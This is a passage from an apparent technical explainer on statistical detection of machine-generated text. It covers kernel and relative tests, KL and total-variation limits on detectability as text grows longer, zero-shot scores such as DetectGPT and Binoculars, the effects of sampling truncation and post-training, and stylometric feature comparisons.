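The modified objective made little difference for ChatGPT alone but a large difference for mixtures of text from several models. It also helped with models absent from training, raising the detection rate for GPT4All-J from 51.3% to 77.7%. For single ChatGPT sentences, with 3,100 training paragraphs, the method did no better than an ordinary classifier with the same network, and both had an AUROC of 0.96. These models are now old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest, but pooling text from several current models could cause the same training problem.

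The method assumes that human texts are more uniform than machine texts, whereas *Human Texts Are Outliers* assumes the opposite. Either assumption can be true, depending on the collection. Human answers to one question set may well be more uniform than the output of three models, while human writing from many sources may well be more varied than the output of one model.

### Closer to people or to machines?

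When human writing comes from an unfamiliar source, a two-sample test can correctly find that it does not match the human reference collection, and the user may then wrongly conclude that a machine wrote it. Song, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Kernel Relative Test for Machine-Generated Text Detection*, trained a kernel on HC3 and applied Zhang and colleagues' test to human answers from another question set, TruthfulQA. The test flagged 88% of these human samples, compared with 10% on HC3.

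Song and colleagues used a relative test, which measures how far new text is from a collection of human writing and from a collection of machine writing. The test flags the text only if the machine collection is significantly closer. They still chose the kernel using Zhang and colleagues' objective. In the TruthfulQA experiments, the relative test flagged every machine sample, from both ChatGPT and GPT-4, and none of the human samples.

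That result required the trained kernel. With a standard Gaussian kernel, the relative test flagged every human sample in the ChatGPT comparison. A relative test also does not measure absolute distance, since a text can be closer to the machine collection than to the human one and still be far from both.

Wacha Bounliphone and colleagues introduced the relative test in 2016 to choose between generative models. With a collection of human texts as the reference, the test can show which of two models produces output significantly closer to that collection under a given kernel.

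### Testing whether two services run the same model

Kernel tests are especially practical when both sources are models, because the tester can draw many responses to the same prompt. Companies that offer an open model such as Llama may run a compressed or otherwise altered version without telling users. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) checks for this by comparing a service's responses with those of the published model.

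The kernel needs no embedding or training. It scores two responses to different prompts as zero. For responses to the same prompt, it counts the positions where both have the same token or character. Compared word by word, "the cat sat" and "the dog sat" match in two of three positions. This measure is crude because one extra word at the start can misalign everything after it, and some different distributions have an MMD of zero under it. But in small samples it was more powerful than a kernel that counts all shared substrings, and more powerful than a kernel that counts only identical responses, which may find no matches at all.

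With 25 prompts and an average of ten responses to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed models and models with a hidden statistical watermark. It was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services running four Llama models and found that the output of 11 differed from that of the weights Meta had released. Each test cost less than a dollar.

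Squared MMD also measures the distance between models. In a comparison of 13 models, those from the same family were generally closer to each other than those of similar size. One company's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original (0.03) as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

A large distance did not always mean a large difference in ability. On programming problems, squared MMD explained about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between two services. Some pairs had a large MMD but almost equal accuracy because both services nearly always failed, one with incorrect code and the other with nonsense. A kernel that compares only whether answers are correct would detect only a gap in accuracy.

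The kernel can compare actions as well as words. *AgentProv* (2026) applies MMD to the tools that an AI agent chooses in response to set prompts. Two choices count as similar only if both the prompt template and the chosen option match, so the squared MMD is the sum of squared differences in how often each option occurs. The test can detect a change in the agent's tool choices even if its prose stays the same.

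## Why does detection get easier with more text?

If a model's word probabilities differ only slightly from a person's, a single word gives almost no evidence of who wrote it. But the evidence adds up over many words, so a detector can classify a long text with near certainty.

### How small differences add up

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this evidence in a form that can be added. For a human text x, take the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the human distribution H and its probability under the model's distribution M. The KL divergence is the average of that logarithm over human texts:

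$$\mathrm{KL}(H\,\|\,M) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim H}\left[\log\frac{H(x)}{M(x)}\right].$$

KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. For the earlier person and model choosing among "use", "employ" and "utilize", it is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.28 nats. Swapping the person and the model gives about 0.35 nats, so KL divergence depends on the order, unlike total variation distance (TV).

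The probability of a text is a product of next-token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum with one term per token. Averaging that sum gives the chain rule:

$$\mathrm{KL}(H\,\|\,M) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim H}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(H(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,M(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

Each term compares the human and model probabilities for the next token, averaged over human-written beginnings. The rule is exact even when the tokens are not independent. It also links detection to training. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) shows that reducing a model's average next-token loss reduces its KL divergence over n-token documents by n times as much.

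Suppose the divergence averages 0.01 nats per token. That is roughly the gap between a person who chooses evenly between two words and a model that picks one of them 57% of the time. Given one such choice, the best detector would be right 53.5% of the time. If every token were an independent choice of this kind, the best detector would count how often the model's preferred word appeared, and its accuracy would rise quickly with length:

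| Tokens | KL divergence | Best accuracy in this example | Pinsker's limit | Bretagnolle–Huber limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 nats | 69% | 75% | 81% |
| 500 | 5 nats | 94% | none | 99.8% |
| 5,000 | 50 nats | over 99.9999% | none | practically 100% |

The last two columns come from inequalities that hold for any two distributions. Pinsker's inequality is

$$\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}.$$

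At 50 tokens it limits TV to 0.5, and therefore accuracy to 75%. Once the KL divergence reaches 2 nats, here at 200 tokens, the limit on TV reaches 1 and no longer rules anything out. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which *On f-Divergences* (2018) presents as a counterpart to Pinsker's, is

$$\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}.$$

It stays below 1 as long as the KL divergence is finite, so some error always remains.

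Both inequalities set only upper limits on detectability, so a large KL divergence does not guarantee that detection will work. If one in a thousand human texts is something the model could never produce, KL(H‖M) is infinite, but that difference alone adds only 0.001 to TV. Infinite values are common in practice because many sampling settings exclude unlikely tokens. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) estimates that typical settings exclude 8–18% of the tokens people choose. At 8%, if the exclusions were independent, about 98% of 50-token human passages would contain at least one token that the model could not have produced. Identifying such a token would require knowing the model's probabilities, prompt and sampling settings.

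### Must detection fail as models improve?

Sadasivan and colleagues, in *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?*, first released in 2023, proved a limit on the AUROC of any detector. The true-positive rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most TV, and it cannot exceed 1. The area under the highest curve that satisfies both conditions gives

$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}.$$

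With a TV of 0.1, AUROC is at most 0.595. They therefore argued that even the best detector would do only marginally better than guessing against a sufficiently good language model. The version published in 2025 is more cautious and presents the theorem as a link between AUROC and TV. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) uses Pinsker's inequality to repeat the stronger argument that as models approach human writing, KL divergence goes to zero, so TV does too, and detection stops working.

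Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a detector often has more than one sample. Someone checking whether a social media account is a bot, for example, can read many of its posts. If the samples are independent and all come from the same source, the TV between collections of n samples approaches 1 as n grows, unless the two distributions are identical. The remaining overlap, 1 − TV, shrinks exponentially. For a distance δ between single samples and a target AUROC of ε, they give a sample size of order

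$$n \sim \frac{1}{\delta^2}\log\frac{1}{1-\epsilon}.$$

In the two-word example, δ is 0.07, so 1/δ² is about 204, and counting over 204 choices gives an accuracy of about 84%. If δ were half as large, reaching the same accuracy would require four times as many choices.

The order-1/δ² sample size is better understood as what suffices in the hardest cases, though Chakraborty and colleagues state it as a minimum. Suppose 1% of a model's sentences were ones no person would write, and the rest matched human writing. Then δ would be 0.01 and 1/δ² would be 10,000, but there would be a 95% chance that just 300 of the model's sentences included at least one of these. The number needed can be as low as order 1/δ but no lower, because the total variation distance between n human samples and n model samples is at most nδ.

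The two theorems are compatible because they apply to different observations. The TV in the AUROC limit is the distance between the human and machine distributions of whatever the detector receives, whether sentences, essays or collections of posts. A TV of 0.1 for single sentences makes one sentence hard to classify, but the TV for sets of 100 sentences may be close to 1. Chakraborty and colleagues put that larger value into the same formula. Schnell also sees no contradiction, because one result concerns distributions that move closer together and the other concerns how much evidence the remaining difference can provide.

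The prediction that detection will fail therefore also depends on models improving fast enough to offset the length of the texts. To guarantee a total variation distance of at most 0.1 through Pinsker's inequality, the total KL divergence must be no more than 0.02 nats. That allows 0.0004 nats per token for a 50-token text but only 0.000004 for a 5,000-token text.

A detector that reads only a short stretch of text is easier to defeat. Cao and Vempala consider detectors that judge k tokens after a given beginning. The rates at which such a detector flags text from the two sources differ by at most √(kr/2), where r is the KL divergence per token. They also prove that minimizing next-token loss can produce a recurrent neural network whose output no detector of limited size can distinguish from the training text by more than a chosen margin. The network's size depends on k but not on the document's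 length. The result assumes that training finds the minimum, and it concerns the training text, so it does not cover what post-training changes.

### When more text does not help

Extra text cannot make the best detector worse, but Schnell points out that it need not reduce the error to zero. If a model writes 90% of its documents exactly as people would and the other 10% in an obviously artificial way, TV is at most 0.1 at any length. The KL divergence of a whole document, KL(H‖M), never exceeds 0.105 nats, so its average per token shrinks towards zero as the document grows.

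Variation among people can have a similar effect. Suppose 90% of people write exactly as the model does, and the other 10% differ from it by 0.1 nats per token. Over 5,000 tokens the average KL divergence is about 50 nats, as in the table, but TV cannot exceed 0.1. A detector could confidently recognize the distinctive 10% as human but could not distinguish everyone else from the model. The theorem about independent samples applies here to many documents by independently chosen writers, but not to sentences from one document, because they share a writer.

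In *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, Garland (2026) bases an argument about university detectors on the diversity of student writing. Whenever student writing and AI output overlap, a detector that judges one text must trade off missed machine texts against false accusations, however good or bad the AI model is. This is correct, but the theorem does not determine the size of the overlap, which might be negligible for long essays from a particular model.

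Weaker dependence mostly makes evidence accumulate more slowly. In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Janga and Zhan (2026) simulated a detector that averages a score over tokens, with a small difference between the human and machine averages. By their formula, the detector needs 298 tokens to catch 80% of machine texts at a 1% false-positive rate when neighboring scores have a correlation of 0.3. It would need about 161 if the scores were independent.

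Chakraborty and colleagues also extended their theorem to dependent sentences, which they divide into independent groups, such as topics. The required n then includes the term

$$\frac{1}{\delta}\sum_j (c_j-1)\rho_j,$$

where c_j is the number of sentences in group j and ρ_j is the strength of their dependence. They conclude that detection remains possible for any δ above zero, which is too strong. If the groups keep the same size as the text gets longer, the sum grows in proportion to n, and for small enough δ no text length satisfies the formula.

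Machine text also contains ordinary phrases that people use just as often, such as "Thank you for your letter". Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts*, model a share α of a machine text's sentences as draws from the human distribution. If sentences are independent, this reduces the distance δ to (1 − α)δ, so a detector needs about four times as many sentences when half of them are human-like.

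### Measured effects of length

Janga and Zhan also tested real detectors on passages cut to between 10 and 200 tokens. The human passages came from Wikipedia, news articles and Amazon reviews, and the machine passages from two small, older models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. One detector, Binoculars, compares the predictions of two language models. Another averages the log-probabilities that GPT-2 assigns to the tokens. With thresholds set separately for each length to flag about 5% of human passages, they caught these shares of machine passages:

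| Tokens | Binoculars | GPT-2 log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5% | 3.7% |
| 50 | 21.6% | 9.7% |
| 100 | 29.3% | 20.8% |
| 200 | 59.1% | 36.3% |

Part of the last increase could come from a change in the mix of texts, because few of the news articles were 200 tokens long. But Binoculars also improved within each kind of text. Its detection rate for reviews rose from 41% at 50 tokens to 85% at 200 tokens, and its rate for Wikipedia rose from about 11% to 34%. From the GPT-2 scores, Janga and Zhan estimate that this detector would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% of machine passages, well beyond the lengths they tested.

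A detector needs less text when it knows which model may have written the text. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) evaluates text with the same model that generated the machine text. AUROC came within two percentage points of its 150-token value in 75 tokens or fewer for every combination of model and dataset. Factual passages needed more tokens than other kinds of text.

Chakraborty and colleagues found that a simple classifier based on word counts had an AUROC of 0.73 with one text and 0.97 with two from the same source. If the scores were normally distributed, a second independent text would raise AUROC only to about 0.81, so some of the improvement may come from how the researchers built the pairs or retrained the classifier.

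### Comparing results at different lengths

Detection accuracies are comparable only when the texts are the same length. In the two-word example, the same difference in writing gives 69% accuracy at 50 tokens and 94% at 500. Someone who compared one model's short replies with another model's essays could conclude that the essays were less human only because they were longer. Janga and Zhan recommend reporting length alongside accuracy in every evaluation.

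A detector's threshold may also suit only one passage length. When Janga and Zhan applied a Binoculars threshold set on 200-token passages to 10-token passages, it flagged 29.4% of the human ones instead of about 5%, because averages over fewer tokens vary more. By contrast, the GPT-2 detector's false-positive rate fell to 1.0%. Short human passages had lower average log-probabilities, probably because the first tokens have little context to make them predictable, so the GPT-2 detector flagged fewer of them.

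A rate per token makes different lengths easier to compare. For two models, researchers can compute the KL divergence between their next-token probabilities at each position and average it over a passage, as *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) does. For human writing nobody knows the next-token probabilities, but a detector's results still give a lower bound. Rearranging the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives

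$$\mathrm{KL} \ge -\ln(1-\mathrm{TV}^2).$$

Pangram 4.1's results put TV at about 0.97 or more, which implies a KL divergence of at least about 2.8 nats per text. If the texts averaged 500 tokens, that would be about 0.006 nats per token. The true rate could be far higher, because once accuracy is near 100%, a larger divergence barely raises it. Testing shorter excerpts, where the detector still makes mistakes, can give a more informative bound.

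The rate can also be expressed as the amount of text needed for a decision. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) compares two models with a sequential test, which adds up the log-ratio of their probabilities token by token and stops when the total crosses a threshold. At 0.01 nats per token, with a 1% chance of error in either direction, this test would need about 450 tokens on average, while a test with its length fixed in advance would need nearly 1,100. Both figures assume that the tester knows both distributions and that evidence accumulates steadily, so a real detector comparing human and machine writing would usually need more.

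## What do detectors based on probability measure?

Some detectors need no labelled examples of human and machine writing. They run a text through a language model, called the scoring model, and compute a score from the probabilities it assigns to the text's tokens. Researchers call these detectors zero-shot, although users still need some texts to choose a threshold.

If the distributions of model and human text were both known, the best possible score would be the log-ratio, which is the text's log-probability under the model that may have written it minus its log-probability under the human distribution. An available language model can supply the first term, at least roughly. Nobody knows the second term, and zero-shot detectors differ mainly in what they use in its place.

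### Probabilities and ranks

The simplest detector leaves the human term out. It averages the log-probabilities of the tokens and flags the text if the average is high. Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019), in *GLTR*, built a visual tool around this idea. For each word, the tool computes its probability, its rank among all the words the model could have predicted, and the entropy of the prediction,

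$$H_t = -\sum_v p(v\mid x_{<t})\,\log p(v\mid x_{<t}).$$

Entropy is low when the model puts most of its probability on a few words, and rises as that probability spreads over more. The tool colors a word green if it is among the model's 10 most likely words, yellow if it is in the top 100, red if it is in the top 1,000 and purple beyond that.

In a comparison of 150 human and 150 machine texts, the human texts used words outside GPT-2's top 100 predictions 2.41 times as often. When words were colored by their rank in GPT-2's predictions, a simple classifier given only the share of words in each color had an AUROC of 0.87, against 0.71 for average probability and 0.63 for word counts. Seeing the colors raised 35 students' accuracy at identifying machine text from 54% to 72%.

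Some of the machine texts came from a version of GPT-2 that could pick only from its 40 most probable tokens at each step. Every token in these texts was therefore in the top 40 by that model's ranking, so the ranks partly revealed the sampling rule. Gehrmann and colleagues state that GLTR relies on the assumption that systems sample mainly from their most probable tokens.

### Comparing a text with its alternatives

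Average log-probability depends heavily on subject matter. A person's remark that the sky is blue may well be more probable than a technical paragraph by a model. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, therefore compared each text with slightly altered versions of itself. A second model, T5, which fills gaps in text, replaces random two-word spans covering about 15% of the words. The scoring model then computes the log-probability of the original and of about 100 altered versions. The score is the difference

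$$d(x) = \log p(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\big[\log p(\tilde{x})\big],$$

where x̃ is an altered version. In practice, DetectGPT also divides by a measure of how much the altered versions vary.

A toy model shows the calculation. It continues "The soup" with a verb and an adjective, chosen independently:

| Verb | Adjective | Probability | Log-probability (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| was | good | 1/2 | −1 |
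| tasted | great | 1/4 | −2 |
| looked | odd | 1/8 | −3 |
| smelled | thin | 1/8 | −3 |

"The soup was good" has a log-probability of −1 − 1 = −2. Its altered versions might be "tasted good" (−3), "looked good" (−4), "was great" (−3) and "was odd" (−4). Their mean is −3.5, so d is 1.5. "The soup tasted odd" has a log-probability of −5. Its altered versions, "was odd" (−4), "looked odd" (−6), "tasted good" (−3) and "tasted thin" (−5), have a mean of −4.5, so d is −0.5. The first sentence is at a peak because every change makes it less probable. The second is on a slope because some changes make it more probable and others make it less so.

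Mitchell and colleagues call this property curvature. If small changes to a text were steps in a continuous space, d would be proportional to how sharply the log-probability bends downwards around the text, averaged over directions. On news articles generated by GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier zero-shot method.

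DetectGPT is slow, because the scoring model has to process every altered version from scratch. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, removed this step. Their detector keeps the text fixed and, at each position, samples alternatives to that one token from the model's prediction. One pass through the text supplies all the probabilities needed. The score is

$$d(x) = \frac{\log p(x)-\tilde\mu}{\tilde\sigma},$$

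where μ̃ and σ̃ are the mean and standard deviation of the total log-probability of the sampled alternatives. If one model does both the sampling and the scoring, no sampling is necessary, because the numerator equals

$$\sum_t \big[\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t}) + H_t\big].$$

In the toy model, the entropy is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 at each of the two positions, so μ̃ is −3.5. The variance is 0.6875 per position, so σ̃ is about 1.17. "The soup was good" scores (−2 + 3.5)/1.17 = 1.28, and "The soup tasted odd" scores (−5 + 3.5)/1.17 = −1.28.

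Bao and colleagues tested the method on text from five older models, using each model to score its own output. It ran about 340 times faster than DetectGPT and had a higher AUROC (0.989 against 0.955). Log-probability alone had an AUROC of 0.87 and entropy alone 0.50, no better than guessing. Entropy helps when combined with log-probability because it shows how probable a typical choice would have been at that point in the text.

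### Hidden prompts and Binoculars

A detector usually has the response but not the prompt. A model might give the word "capybara" a probability of 30% after a request for a story about a capybara, but one in a million without the request. Leaving out the prompt would then lower the text's log-probability by 12.6 nats on that word alone, making the text look less like model output than it should. Text can also look more like model output than it should. For example, "4, 5, 6" is highly probable after "1, 2, 3", whoever writes it.

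Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call this the capybara problem. Their detector, Binoculars, uses two similar models, p and q, and divides the text's log-perplexity by its log cross-perplexity:

$$B(x) = \frac{-\sum_t \log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{-\sum_t\sum_v q(v\mid x_{<t})\,\log p(v\mid x_{<t})}.$$

Log-perplexity is the average negative log-probability per token, and the number of tokens cancels in the ratio. The denominator is the value the numerator would have on average if q had chosen each token, given the same preceding text. An unusual subject tends to make both models' predictions less certain, which raises both the numerator and the denominator.

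Suppose p is the toy model and q is the same model with the probabilities of "was" and "tasted" swapped. The denominator is 1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 2 for the verb and 1.75 for the adjective, or 3.75 in total. "The soup was good" scores 2/3.75 = 0.53, and "The soup tasted odd" scores 5/3.75 = 1.33. Low scores indicate machine text.

Hans and colleagues used two versions of Falcon-7B, the base model as q and the instruction-tuned one as p, with a threshold of 0.901. GPT-4's paragraph about a capybara astrophysicist had a higher perplexity than the average human text, but its Binoculars score was 0.73, well within the machine range. The detector caught over 90% of ChatGPT's texts in three collections of news, stories and student essays, at a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

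Other scores show that Binoculars does not measure how human a text is. The US Constitution scored 0.76, because language models have largely memorized it. Random strings of tokens averaged 1.35, further from the machine range than the human average of about 1. The score measures how unpredictable a text is relative to tokens chosen by q, so unusual prose and gibberish can both score high.

### Why model text is often highly probable

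If q writes a long text by sampling from its full distribution at temperature 1, with no hidden prompt, the text's Binoculars score will be close to 1 by the definition of the denominator. This is about the human average. Similarly, a model's untruncated samples average about zero on Fast-DetectGPT when the same model scores them. Machine text stands out on these scores when something has made it more predictable than text sampled plainly from the scoring models.

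One cause is truncation, which removes improbable tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, while top-p (nucleus) sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p sampling and compared the perplexity of human and machine text under GPT-2 Large. Perplexity is the exponential of log-perplexity, so lower values mean more predictable text.

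| Text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 |
| GPT-2 Large, untruncated, temperature 1 | 22.73 |
| GPT-2 Large, temperature 0.9 | 10.25 |
| GPT-2 Large, top-p with p = 0.95 | 13.13 |

The untruncated samples were much less predictable than human text. Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to the tens of thousands of improbable tokens at each step, which together receive too much probability. Sampling eventually picks a token that makes no sense, and the model then continues from the text containing it. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that discarding tokens below a suitable probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has nonzero probability under the true distribution.

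Truncation makes text more coherent but leaves a statistical trace. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito and Callison-Burch, 2019) compared top-k, top-p and untruncated sampling. It concluded that better sampling methods had mainly made text more convincing to human readers, while introducing abnormalities that automatic detectors found easily. Even passages of several sentences fooled expert readers more than 30% of the time.

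The toy model shows how quickly the trace builds up. If the model is limited to its top two words, it picks them with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. The average log-probability per word, measured with the original probabilities, rises from −1.75 to −1.33. Over 100 such positions, the Fast-DetectGPT score would average about 5, compared with 0 for untruncated samples.

People sometimes use the tokens that truncation removes. *The Truncation Blind Spot* reports that, across five open models, the typical human token ranks first or second in the model's predictions, but the mean rank is between 50 and 155 because a few tokens rank very low. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 kept about 92% of the probability and excluded 8.8% of the tokens people had chosen, so people used the excluded tokens about as often as the models predicted. This average agreement suggests that much of the gap between human and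 machine text came from the sampling rule rather than the models' probabilities, though it does not show that each prediction was right. Classifiers that used only average log-probability and the variety of word sequences had a mean AUROC of about 0.97 across 1.8 million machine texts sampled in different ways.

Lowering the temperature has a similar effect, and the Fast-DetectGPT numerator is especially sensitive to it. When the temperature falls slightly below 1, the log-probability with which a model generates a given text changes in proportion to that numerator. If the scoring model also generated the text, no other score is better at telling samples drawn at this slightly lower temperature from samples drawn at temperature 1. NTS, a detector from 2026, uses this sensitivity directly. *SPADE* (2026) describes it as scoring the text at a high and a low temperature and taking the difference.

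Post-training can make text more predictable even with untruncated sampling at temperature 1. *Alignment Imprint* (Wu, Huang et al., 2026) describes post-training as moving probability towards a narrower set of preferred responses. A base model used for scoring then tends to assign high probabilities to an assistant's text, because the assistant favors wordings that were already common.

### What a positive result shows

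If human and machine texts had exactly the same distribution, no probability score could separate them, whatever the formula or scoring model. So if a detector does better than chance, the distributions differ. The difference may come from the model, the sampling method, or the prompts.

Detection can succeed because of a model's errors, its sampling settings or its prompts. Hans and colleagues treat success as evidence that current language models represent human writing imperfectly, but even a perfect model would be detectable if sampled with top-p truncation. It would also be detectable if it received only requests for capybara stories and the human texts were ordinary news. Isolating the model's own error requires untruncated samples at temperature 1, with the model and the people continuing the same openings.

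Bao and colleagues argue instead that detection works because models learn how people write collectively, whereas an individual writes from meaning and intention and so has no bias towards probable words. But a model that had learned the collective distribution of whole texts would also produce individuals' improbable choices, as often as people make them, so the contrast between individual and collective writing cannot by itself explain why detection works.

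Unreported truncation may plausibly explain two early results. Mitchell and colleagues describe their main samples as drawn from the raw distribution at temperature 1. Yet log-probability alone separated GPT-2's news articles from human ones with an AUROC of 0.86, so the machine articles were mostly more probable than the human ones. Holtzman and colleagues had found that untruncated samples from a smaller GPT-2 were less probable than human text. In the Fast-DetectGPT study, machine texts scored about 3 and human texts about 0, although untruncated samples should average about 0 when scored by the model that generated them. *The Truncation Blind Spot* warns that default settings in text-generation software can truncate more strictly than the stated setting. When Mitchell and colleagues explicitly applied top-k and top-p sampling, DetectGPT's average AUROC on news barely changed, from 0.97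 to 0.98.

Sampling settings can also matter more than the choice of detector. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) tested 37 configurations of these settings and found that modest changes could make near-perfect detectors fail.

### Choosing the scoring model

Developers of many leading models do not release the probabilities that these detectors need, so testers have to score the text with another model. Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2024) found in *Smaller Language Models are Better Zero-shot Machine-Generated Text Detectors* that small models often work better for this than large ones. They tried 23 scoring models, with between 70 million and 6.7 billion parameters, on text from about 15 other models. The table gives the AUROC for two models from Meta's OPT family, one with 125 million parameters and one with 6.7 billion.

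| Scoring model | GPT-4 text, curvature | GPT-4 text, log-probability | OPT-125M text, log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.40 |

The small model was much better than the large one at detecting GPT-4's text with DetectGPT's curvature score, but the two were equally good with plain log-probability, so the advantage of small models depends on the formula as well as the text. The large model's AUROC of 0.40 on text from OPT-125M is worse than guessing because it assigned higher probabilities to the human texts than to OPT-125M's output.

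Mireshghallah and colleagues explain the pattern by how closely a scoring model fits human writing. A large model gives human text a high probability, so machine text stands out less. Small models fit human text less well, but they still give high probabilities to text from models of their own size or larger. Partly trained versions of a model also detected machine text better than the final version did. The ideal log-ratio subtracts the text's log-probability under the human distribution. A very good base model approximates that distribution, so using its log-probability alone as evidence of machine authorship gives that term the wrong sign.

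A scoring model that resembles the source still helps detection. DetectGPT worked best when a model scored its own text. *kNNProxy* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a fixed scoring model's predictions to resemble those of a source whose probabilities are unavailable. It stores short contexts from the source's text, each with the token that followed it. At every position in a new text, it retrieves the most similar stored contexts and mixes the tokens that followed them into the scoring model's prediction. Its average AUROC across eight recent commercial models was 0.990, compared with 0.893 for Fast-DetectGPT with an unadjusted scoring model. The method is less simple than zero-shot detection because it needs a collection of machine text, but it doesn't need labelled human text.

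### Contrasting an assistant with its base model

A base model imitates existing writing, so it can stand in for the missing human term. The score is then the text's log-probability under a post-trained model minus its log-probability under the corresponding base model. An ordinary sentence such as "The sky is blue" has a high probability under both models, so the two terms mostly cancel.

Wu and colleagues derive what the difference measures in an idealized account of post-training. They model instruction tuning as multiplying the base model's probability for each text by exp(V(x)), where V(x) represents how well the text meets the standards behind the training examples. RLHF rewards high-scoring text but penalizes KL divergence from the instruction-tuned model. The best solution to that trade-off multiplies the probability by exp(R(x)/β), where R is the reward and β the strength of the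 penalty. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log P_{\text{assistant}}(x) - \log P_{\text{base}}(x) = \frac{R(x)}{\beta} + V(x) - C,$$

where C is the same for every text. The difference measures how much post-training has favored the text. Real training does not reach this exact solution, so the formula describes the tendency and not the precise value.

To test the idea, they scored text by GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a Llama 2 base model and its post-trained version. The average AUROC for each kind of writing was:

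| Score | News | Stories | Research abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base log-probability | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Assistant log-probability | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Difference | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Weighted and standardized difference | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The weighted version multiplies each token's difference by its negative log-probability under the assistant, then standardizes the total as Fast-DetectGPT does. A difference computed from Meta's models detects text from three other companies' models, so post-training at different companies must favor some of the same properties.

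The plain difference is less reliable on more varied text. Its average AUROC over four larger benchmarks was 0.86, barely above the 0.84 for Binoculars, and on one of them it scored 0.70 while Binoculars scored 0.83. The weighted version averaged 0.92.

Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Response, Always a Response*, add a substitute for the missing prompt. Their detector, EchoPrompt, does not try to recover the user's actual request. It places the same general statement before every text, to the effect that an AI assistant generated what follows in response to a user. With c for this statement and n for the number of tokens, the score is

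$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=2}^{n}\big[\log P_{\text{assistant}}(x_t\mid c,x_{<t}) - \log P_{\text{base}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})\big].$$

The statement raised the probability of machine text more than that of human text, even when a single base model computed both probabilities. In the full detector, it improved AUROC by 13 to 15 percentage points with a small Qwen pair and by about 5 points with a larger Llama pair. Most of the improvement came from the clause about responding to a user's request, and little from telling the model that it was an AI assistant.

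Across five benchmark settings, EchoPrompt averaged an AUROC of 0.956, compared with 0.949 for an earlier method that contrasts an assistant model with a base model and 0.901 for Binoculars. Its advantage over the earlier method was larger at a false-positive rate of 1%, where EchoPrompt detected 82% of machine texts and the earlier method detected 73%. But scores from different papers are hard to compare. On one benchmark, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.92 in the EchoPrompt study and 0.78 in the *Alignment Imprint* study, probably at least partly because the studies used different scoring models.

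EchoPrompt's AUROC was still about 0.99 when its developers compared human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions, which suggests that it detects more than the form of an answer. The AUROC fell to 0.825 on text from GPT-2, GPT-3 and other models used to continue text rather than to answer as an assistant. The score therefore depends heavily on the effects of assistant training, and a base model's text could differ from human writing in many other ways without scoring high.

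## Which words and constructions mark model text?

A probability score can separate model text from human text without showing which words or constructions differ. Linguists find these differences by comparing how often each feature occurs in the two kinds of text. Researchers who have no labeled machine text can instead track how word frequencies in published writing have changed since ChatGPT appeared.

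### Grammar and vocabulary in matched texts

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues collected 12,000 English texts of six kinds: academic writing, news, fiction, speech (such as podcast transcripts), blogs, and film and television scripts. Six models each continued a passage of about 500 words from every text, and the researchers compared the results with the author's own next 500 words. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. After the researchers removed cases where a model refused or gave an unusably short answer, 8,290 texts remained.

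For every passage, they then counted 66 features from a list by the linguist Douglas Biber. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, used the counts to sort passages into seven sources (people and the six models). It was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing, and most of its mistakes confused two sizes of the same model. It labeled 4.2% of the model passages as human and 9.8% of the human passages as model-written. These error rates imply a total variation distance (TV) of at least about 0.86 between the human and the pooled model passages.

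The table gives each model's rate for some of the features as a percentage of the human rate.

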